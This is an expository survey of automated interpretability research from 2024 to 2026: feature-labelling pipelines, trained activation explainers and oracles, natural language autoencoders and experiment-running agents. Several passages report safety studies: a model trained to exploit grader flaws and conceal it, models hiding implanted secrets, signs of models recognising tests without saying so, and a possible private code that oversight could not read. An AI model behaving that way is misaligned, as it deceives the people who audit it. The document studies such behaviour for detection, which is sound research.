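Researchers outside the large companies needed a cheaper method. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, released a first version of one and estimated that it could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. That is a fall from about 13 cents per feature to less than a tenth of a cent. The full account is Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2024. Its main subject models were Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the pipeline has three steps:

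1. **Collect activations.** The subject model and its autoencoder process 10 million tokens of web text, and a program records where each feature fires.
2. **Write a label.** The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, sees 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each excerpt gives their strengths. The explainer writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. **Score the label.** A second copy of the model gets the label and tries to tell 100 new activating texts from 100 texts on which the feature is silent. The activating texts include ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation.

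In the second step, labels written from the top texts alone tend to be narrow, but a wide sample of excerpts can hide the pattern. For one feature, the top texts led to a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. The feature also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and a label written from its whole range covered these and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Another feature's top texts were plainly about food, often leftovers, and produced a label that scored 0.89. The wide sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. On average, wide sampling did slightly better.

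To score labels, Paulo and colleagues replaced predicting exact activations with simpler tasks. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on both. Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns texts into vectors and checks whether the label's vector is closer to those of the activating texts than to those of other texts. Surprisal scoring measures whether reading the label first makes the activating texts easier for a language model to predict.

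The table shows how closely each method's ranking of labels agreed with the older simulation scores and with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Costs are for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer in the first two rows and the last row.

| Method | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 cents |
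| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 cents |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.05 cents |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | 3.6 cents |

Fuzzing scores agree with human ratings somewhat better than simulation scores do, and they cost a fifth as much. The human ratings cover only 81 features, so the difference in agreement could be due to chance, but there is little sign that the cheaper score is worse. Writing a label cost about 0.02 cents, far less than checking it.

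The scores can still differ sharply for a single label. One feature, which fires on words like "is" in certain sentences, got a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the right kind of word, so the scorer could recognize when the correct words were marked, but it was too vague about in which sentences those words activate the feature.

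A fifth method, intervention scoring, is for features that are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. The researchers amplify a feature while the subject model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that another model assigns to the label. One feature in Gemma had no simple pattern in its inputs but made the model write words connected with reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some apparent failures of labelling came from describing a feature's inputs instead of its effect on the output.

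### A label that is too broad

Detection and fuzzing include texts that do not activate the feature, which should penalize labels that are too broad. In practice the penalty is weak because those texts are chosen at random, as were half of OpenAI's texts in 2023.

Suppose a feature fires only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the explainer labels it "bridges". Out of 10,000 random excerpts, one mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and 19 mention other bridges. The label fits all 20, including the one on which the feature fires, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 5%.

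This would barely affect the detection score. All 100 activating texts mention a bridge, so the scorer classifies them correctly. Among the 100 silent texts, the expected number that mention another bridge is about 0.2. The label would therefore score 0.999 on average, compared with 1 for the correct label, "the Golden Gate Bridge".

A better test would use texts that do not activate the feature but resemble those that do. EleutherAI tried taking such texts from features with similar directions, but its method did not properly handle features that activate together. Paulo and colleagues describe this kind of test as a potential approach and did not include it in their main scores. They cite two other projects in which a significant fraction of labels were not specific enough to distinguish similar features. EleutherAI also had a model write ten new texts from each label, and for a significant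 fraction of labels the texts did not activate the feature. The model may have written some of the texts poorly, but this result is what one would expect if labels often left out part of the context a feature needs.

### Better explainers or easier units

Paulo and colleagues varied the explainer and the unit separately, which makes it possible to see how much each contributed. These are median scores:

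| Unit explained | Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 features | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, 131,000 features | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 131,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, 131,000 features | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16,000 features | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, neurons | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
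| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With the same explainer, switching from neurons to features raised the fuzzing score by 0.14 in Gemma and 0.26 in Llama. The comparison favoured the neurons, because it counted only the 32 most active ones on each token, which made them sparser and easier to explain. With the same features, making the explainer roughly nine times larger raised the score by 0.06, and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it no further. Most of the improvement since 2023 therefore came from a human idea, explaining features instead of neurons.

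Better labels may still have been possible despite that plateau. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's scores. Detection and fuzzing also give little credit for precision, as the bridge example shows, so a better explainer could write more precise labels without scoring noticeably higher. On 100 features, human labels had a median simulation score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for those of the larger Llama. People were therefore still ahead on simulation, the most detailed test, though the models had matched them on detection and fuzzing, which take less compute.

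A rise in label scores can come from features that are easy to describe but reveal little about how the model works. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Claude's labels for the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than its labels for the real model's features. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them trivial to describe. Jermyn's ratings and the test of output tokens, however, favoured the real model.

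### Replacing activations with predictions from labels

If labels captured everything important about the features, a model should still work when predictions made from the labels replace its real activations. Bricken and colleagues suggested this test in 2023 but estimated that it would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) made the test affordable by using a small model, Pythia-160M, and rewriting only one of its layers.

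They first trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. They then gave Llama 3 8B each feature's label and the text, and it predicted an activation from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled the predictions to match each feature's usual range, kept the 32 highest, and fed them back into Pythia in place of the real activations. Ten thousand texts required about 327 million predictions.

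With the transcoder alone, using its real activations, Pythia predicted text about as well as a version that had received 25% of its training. With predicted activations, it did only as well as a version that had received 10–15%. Setting the transcoder's output to zero, which removes the layer's contribution entirely, did about the same damage, so by this measure the full set of labels added almost nothing. When the researchers used predicted activations for only a random subset of the features, the result was worse than setting those features to zero.

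False alarms explain most of the failure. The labels' specificity, the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly marked as inactive, was about 80%. Since 32,736 features should be inactive on each token, that gives about 6,500 false alarms, compared with 32 real activations. Even a specificity of 99% would give about 327 false alarms, ten times the number of real activations. Specificity would have to reach 99.9% for the two numbers to be about equal. Rescaling removed many false alarms, but it also removed correct predictions.

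The test is very demanding because it requires tens of thousands of one-sentence labels to work together. The predictor was also a small model, and a stronger one might have made fewer mistakes with the same labels. Performance rose above the level of a deleted layer when the researchers rescaled the predictions with the exact distribution for the test texts, and they expected a larger sample to give a similar benefit. Labels with higher detection scores also had better specificity, so these scores, which take little compute, are somewhat informative. But a label can be good enough for a person browsing a dictionary of features and still be far too imprecise to replace the feature itself.

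Some of the fault lies with the labels rather than the features. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested features without labels. They showed a judge five texts, four of which activated a feature, and asked the judge to pick the one that did not. On 105 features from a small model, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and only one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated closely with the human scores (0.83), though people mostly found the features somewhat easier than Claude did.

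People can therefore often recognize a feature's pattern without a description, and reducing the pattern to one sentence may lose much of what they recognize. However, the odd text was usually unrelated to the other four, so this test also would not distinguish between closely related features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for bridges in general. The October 2026 finding that about half of automated descriptions were too broad suggests that explainers had not solved this problem two years after the pipeline appeared.

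## 2024 to 2026: models trained to describe neurons and activations

The explainers described so far were general-purpose language models following a prompt. From October 2024, researchers trained models specifically to write explanations. The first of these models still worked from example texts, and they scored higher than a human expert at describing neurons. Later models take an activation as input and describe it in plain language. These later models often invent details, and it is unclear how much they add to methods that use less compute.

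### Sampling, ranking and distilling

At the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. (MLP neurons are the kind OpenAI had explained in GPT-2.) A neuron in this model can take negative as well as positive values, so each got two descriptions. One neuron, for instance, has high values on the eastern Sierra and east-coast breweries and strongly negative ones on the Pacific Northwest. The method has four steps:

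1. **Collect texts.** A program runs chats and web pages through the model and saves the excerpts on which each neuron's value is most extreme.
2. **Sample many descriptions.** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sees 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most active tokens marked, and writes a description. It does this again and again with different excerpts and a different worked example.
3. **Rank them.** A simulator uses each description to predict the neuron's activations on 25 new excerpts, 20 of them strongly activating and five random. The description with the highest simulation score wins.
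4. **Distil the winners.** The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, so that its first attempts would resemble the earlier winners.

They then used the trained explainer to write 25 descriptions for each direction of every neuron and kept the best. They later distilled the results into an explainer with only 8 billion parameters, which scored slightly higher.

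Sampling helps because the attempts vary widely. For one neuron in the last layer, GPT-4o-mini's guesses included official documentation (which scored 0.01), certain capital letters (0.28), and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" (0.86).

Ranking so many attempts required a cheap simulator. Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly, first from randomly chosen descriptions and then from those that scored highest with the first simulator. Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and simulation cost $5,174, for a total of about $0.046 per neuron, including rejected attempts.

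The average score of the best description rose with the number of samples, k, along a power law with a ceiling. Such a curve has the form

S(k) = c − a·k^(−b)

where c is the ceiling, and a and b determine how quickly the score approaches it. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 for c, a and b, a single description would score 0.30 on average, the best of 4 would score 0.45, the best of 25 would score 0.54, and the best of 100 only 0.57. Choi and colleagues fitted their curve to the results for up to 25 samples, and it correctly predicted the averages for up to 50. Distillation raised the ceiling. It also saved samples, since the original explainer would have needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's 50.

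This is a small example of the try-and-filter approach that Leike later proposed for research in general. Variety seems to have mattered more than careful reasoning, since scores fell when GPT-4o-mini had to reason step by step before answering, and the researchers suspected that this made its descriptions less diverse. But this approach depends on having a score to filter by.

### The comparison with a human expert

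Four people described several neurons each. The one who consistently scored highest, a co-author of the study, then described 100 randomly chosen neurons. This expert saw the same example texts as the explainer and could score each attempt with the trained simulator and revise it. The expert spent six hours on the task, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron, and made about three attempts at each, while the explainer made 25. For both the expert and the explainer, the researchers picked the description that scored best on one set of texts and tested it on another.

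| Simulator | Machine's average | Expert's average | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row is a check on the first, because the trained simulator was trained on descriptions by a similar explainer and might have favoured that explainer's phrasing. The machine's descriptions still scored higher with a simulator that lacked this training, but the gap was smaller and the evidence for it weaker.

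"Better than an expert" therefore means that the best of 25 machine descriptions predicted activations somewhat better than the best of about three quickly written human ones. The machine and human descriptions can be almost identical. For one neuron, both said that it responds to terms related to reinforcement learning, and they differed only in the examples they listed. The machine's description scored 0.83 and the human's 0.74, a larger difference than the average gap between machine and expert, yet anyone using the two descriptions would treat them as the same.

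As in 2023, most of the test texts activated the neuron strongly, and such texts seldom show when a description is too broad. Users of Transluce's software found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that measures precision. They did not test whether the descriptions captured a neuron's effect on the model's output, or whether an expert with a day per neuron, free to run experiments, would have written better ones.

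This result belongs to score improvement, one of the three levels of research work, and at that level the machine did better. It does not measure progress since 2023, when the average score was 0.151, because the subject model and the texts had also changed, as Choi and colleagues pointed out.

### Explaining a direction without example texts

A feature's direction is a list of numbers, so an explainer could take those numbers as input instead of example texts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. A language model normally begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers replaced one embedding with a feature's direction and asked the model what kinds of input activate that feature.

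The training answers were existing labels for sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, so the explainer learned to imitate the output of older labelling pipelines. A language model then judged how well the explainer's answers matched the labels of 1,550 features left out of training. The researchers also computed simulation scores with a simulator that Transluce has released, including some for whole activations, which the explainer had not seen in training.

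| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with existing labels | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with its activations aligned first | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
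| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The trained explainer slightly outscored the labels it had learned from, which had a simulation score of 0.43. With only 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores.

Li and colleagues concluded that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, because Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than the larger 70B model did. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier and separate model, explained it just as well. The 70B model's score on whole activations also rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage may come from having activations in a similar format, as the researchers' own analysis suggests, rather than from self-knowledge.

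They also trained models to predict the results of experiments. In one type of experiment, similar to Huang and colleagues' swaps, they replace an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. Qwen3 8B predicted the exact result for itself 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama and 5% for Qwen without training. Such predictions could help researchers choose which experiments to run, but at 64% accuracy they can't replace the experiments.

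### Answering any question about an activation

Li and colleagues' explainers handle a few fixed kinds of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer arbitrary ones. An activation oracle receives one or more activations from the subject model, plus a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, near the start of the network:

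h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore gets the direction of v but not its original length.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the hidden instructions a chatbot was following, such as what tone it should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
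- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations

The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can produce it from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

The main tests used subject models with an implanted secret. In the Taboo test, for instance, researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle's training included no activations from such models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%.

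In another test, the subject model had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to recover a fact from the activations on a person's name. The oracles succeeded about 14% of the time for open models and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open subject models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models had learned, though some of it may not have been present in those activations.

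### Learning to describe activations without labels

Training on labels or questions with known answers is limited to things researchers can already check. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic) introduced natural language autoencoders, which remove this limit. The method uses two copies of the subject model. The first, the verbalizer, takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. If it succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

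The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model is probably processing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the FVE is between 0.3 and 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor continues to train on the new descriptions. The final FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

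The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable or true, so training could produce a private code between the two copies. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

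They also tested whether the descriptions matter to the subject model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with a rhyme for the new version, such as "mouse" or "house".

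In pre-release testing, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

### Invented content

All these methods produce fluent text whether or not it is correct. Li and colleagues' explainers learn from noisy labels, and a wrong prediction about an experiment has the same form as a right one. The researchers say people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

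Another problem with activation oracles is that the question itself suggests an answer. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles. When they asked one why Claude had given a certain answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a story about how users choose memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also change their oracles' scores by ten percentage points.

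*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text from an activation and answering from that text, as any reader of the text could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained further on a particular subject model could stop reporting its hidden concept, so an auditor relying on their answers would miss it, even though a simple classifier could still detect the concept inside the oracle.

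Natural language autoencoders make false claims at a substantial rate, even though they are given no question that could prompt an invented answer. For a text about the records of a Korean dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king or a book that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

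Such errors probably persist because the training reward barely penalizes them. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may produce almost the same reconstruction as naming the right one. Consistent with this, deleting a false but related claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, and deleting a true claim hurt it most. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more of the same training would probably not reduce it.

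The claims that matter most for safety, such as whether a model is treating a conversation as a test, can't be checked against the text the way a claim about a king can. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this in the descriptions of 50 tokens per conversation. They found such signs in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions showed them. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real, but not that the rates are accurate. In an evaluation about blackmail, Claude mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did.

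### Whether the trained readers add anything

The best evidence for natural language autoencoders comes from an audit. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to find the cause of the model's quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Sparse autoencoders did not help, but agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, agents with the new tool did not find significantly more of the individual quirks, and the result depended on which layer the researchers chose.

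One alternative to activation oracles needs no training. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a searchable database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text it came from. Given a new activation, the model looks up the most similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common, subtracts that theme from the activation and searches again. When asked for the main concepts in a passage, it covered 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle and 1.9 times as much as a method based on sparse autoencoders. It also did better at recovering secrets from models.

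This suggests that, on such tasks, oracles mostly retrieve patterns from their training data in compressed form. The database also has gaps, such as legislation, where it did poorly until the researchers added some legal documents. But adding documents is much easier than retraining an oracle, and a person can read the retrieved texts to check the agent's reasoning.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported the least favourable result for all the trained readers. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles. They collected examples of surprising behaviour from models' responses to mostly real user prompts and tested the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and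 "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. They measured accuracy as the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that changes the behaviour above one that doesn't. For Gemma, across different limits on tool use, the tools changed this probability by between −0.012 and +0.004, never distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with other predictor models, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

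The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated a causal link only 0.6% of the time. An implanted secret is easier to find because it shows up as a concept that does not belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of everyday behaviour is already in the prompt and available to the predictor.

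The test is a reason not to assume that success with implanted secrets will carry over to ordinary behaviour, though it does not rule out a benefit when the prompt contains no clue, as with a hidden goal. To check whether the natural language autoencoder had been needed for its published discoveries, the researchers also described four of the behaviours to older Claude models without giving the causes. For each behaviour, a model's first three guesses included the cause suggested by the tool at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1's first guess for the Russian replies was the faulty training data in nine of ten attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

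In the same work, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This task differed from describing features, so the result does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, but it makes a general ability to introspect less likely. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the experiments for only about $1.90 per behaviour, forming hypotheses, testing them with 10 to 15 edited prompts and checking the conclusion.

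## 2024 to 2026: agents that run experiments on model components

In OpenAI's 2023 neuron work, people specified every experiment that GPT-4 took part in. Researchers later trained models to describe activations, but those models ran no experiments of their own. From 2024, researchers gave general-purpose language models tools for studying the components of trained networks and let them decide what to test. These interpretability agents make some of the judgements in the research, such as which experiment to run next and when to stop. It has been surprisingly hard to establish whether this makes their explanations better.

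### MAIA's experiments on image models

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studies the neurons of image models. In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and others had let a language model probe artificial test systems with inputs it chose, but that agent worked only through language and lacked MAIA's library of tools. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham's goal was an "AI researcher" that could run interpretability experiments autonomously.

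MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and a small library of Python functions. GPT-4V gets a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and writes a short program to investigate it. The system runs the program and returns the neuron's activations, with the most active part of each image highlighted. GPT-4V then updates its hypothesis and writes another program, and it continues until it is ready to answer. Its programs can:

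- find the 15 images in a large photo collection that activate the neuron most
- generate new images from a written prompt
- edit an existing image, for instance by swapping a bow tie for a plain shirt
- ask another copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier experiments, what a set of images has in common

MAIA queries another copy of its underlying model to guard against confirmation bias. It also generates and edits images to create cases that expose an overly broad label. The test texts in earlier pipelines rarely contained such cases. For one neuron, MAIA compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

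The researchers first tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image models. They compared its labels with those from MILAN, an older captioning model that labels a neuron in one step from the images that activate it most, and, for a quarter of the neurons, with labels from human experts who used MAIA's tools. They then used each label to predict which new images would activate the neuron. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models and were often about as good as the experts'.

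Nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron, so the researchers also built 85 artificial ones. Some respond to a single concept such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. People recruited online saw the correct label and two descriptions, and picked the description that matched the label better.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
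|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |

MAIA and the experts nearly tied, but the comparison covered only about 21 neurons. The experts also beat MILAN by a wider margin than MAIA did, which suggests they may have been somewhat better than MAIA.

MILAN is a weak baseline for judging the value of experiments, because it lacks GPT-4V's general ability as well as MAIA's tools. A practical task in the same study gives a better comparison. The researchers started with an image classifier trained to recognize four dog breeds from photos in which each breed tended to appear against a particular background. MAIA examined 50 of its neurons and picked 22 that it judged to track the breed and not the background. A new classifier built on those 22 neurons scored 83.7% on photos with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for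 the original and 77.9% for one built on all 50. When GPT-4V picked neurons from a fixed set of images, without running experiments, the resulting classifier scored 69.0%. MAIA also runs on GPT-4V, so the experiments probably account for much of the difference, though the test covered only one small network.

People had to steer MAIA because it drew conclusions from too few samples and sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues did not claim that it could work alone. Its tools also failed on simple requests, such as an image of a flagpole without a flag. A better image generator improved MAIA's labels, so part of any later improvement in such agents could come from better tools.

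MAIA was expensive too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with the newer GPT-4o, which cost about $65 per 100 neurons for one image model and $116 for another. The first run left roughly 10 of every 100 neurons without a description in the first model and 20 in the second. The open models that the researchers tried in place of GPT-4o could not write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using a shortened version of MAIA's instructions with models that run locally, with up to 25 rounds of experiments.

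### InterpAgent's revised labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied a similar loop to features of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Their system, InterpAgent, improves a feature's label as follows:

1. **Start with a one-shot label.** A language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and describes what they have in common.
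2. **Write tests.** The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. **Run them.** Gemma processes the prompts, and a program records the feature's activations.
4. **Score the label.** The agent uses seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the gap between activations on the two sets of prompts.
5. **Revise.** The agent looks at the measures on which the label did worst and writes a new one. It repeats the process up to four times.

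For one feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting. Prompts written from this label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The feature responded to informal French, which every revised label mentioned.

The main result is how often one of the revised labels ranked above the original:

| Model writing the labels | Revised label ranked first | Features |
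|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.3% | 60 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on one-shot labels and that stronger models benefit more. But each original label was compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance (somewhat less often where the loop stopped early). Gemini's revisions ranked first almost exactly that often. Claude's ranked first on 50 of 60 features, when chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first 36.6% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, so it was better than a typical revision.

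The win rates therefore don't show that a typical revision is an improvement. Picking the best of five labels could still help, as it did when Choi and colleagues sampled many descriptions of each neuron. But they tested the winning descriptions on separate texts, while InterpAgent ranks its labels with the same measures that guided the revisions.

Those measures are also noisy. Two of the revised labels for the French feature were almost identical, both describing informal French in discussions of technology. The prompts that should have activated the feature did so 1.39 standard deviations more strongly than the controls under one label, but 0.72 less strongly under the other. The difference must come mostly from which prompts the agent wrote.

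The loop costs about 34 times as much as a one-shot label, but still only 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini. It could be worth the money if it even occasionally fixes labels as wrong as the one for the French feature.

InterpAgent can also search for features when the user has only a topic in mind. Given prompts sorted into categories, a program finds the features or neurons that are more active on one category than on the others. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on a small model trained on Python code, in which Leo Gao and others had already identified four neurons that help to close quotation marks. The search found two of the four in under two minutes, while the manual analysis had taken about a day. But most of the work was ordinary statistics, and the researchers had already done part of the thinking by supplying separate categories for single and double quotation marks.

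### Repeating published circuit analyses

Explaining a circuit is harder than labelling a feature because it requires finding out what each component contributes to the result. The components are mostly attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Programs can already find which components matter for a task, but people still do most of the work of finding out what each one does.

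Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an agent could take over that job. In March 2026 they reported its results on six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| What the subject model does | Subject model | Components | Groups with a shared role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a sentence with the right name | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
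| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Picks an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Completes an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalls the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalls what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

In the name task, which is the best known, GPT-2 should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published explanation, some heads detect that John appears twice, others reduce attention to John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

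The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and investigated one component at a time, given the list of components and 20 example prompts. It could see which tokens a head attends to and read a component's output as though it were the model's next-word prediction (the logit lens). It could also replace a component's output with that component's output on a different prompt, much as Huang and colleagues had done with neurons. It had no tools trained to interpret activations, such as activation oracles.

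In each round, the agent analysed its latest results, wrote several competing hypotheses and chose the next experiments. For head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2, it tried sentences with other verbs, with the names in a different order, and about three people or companies. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not performing the action and promotes that person's name, but does not do this for companies. This is close to the published role of a name mover. Across all the circuits, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds.

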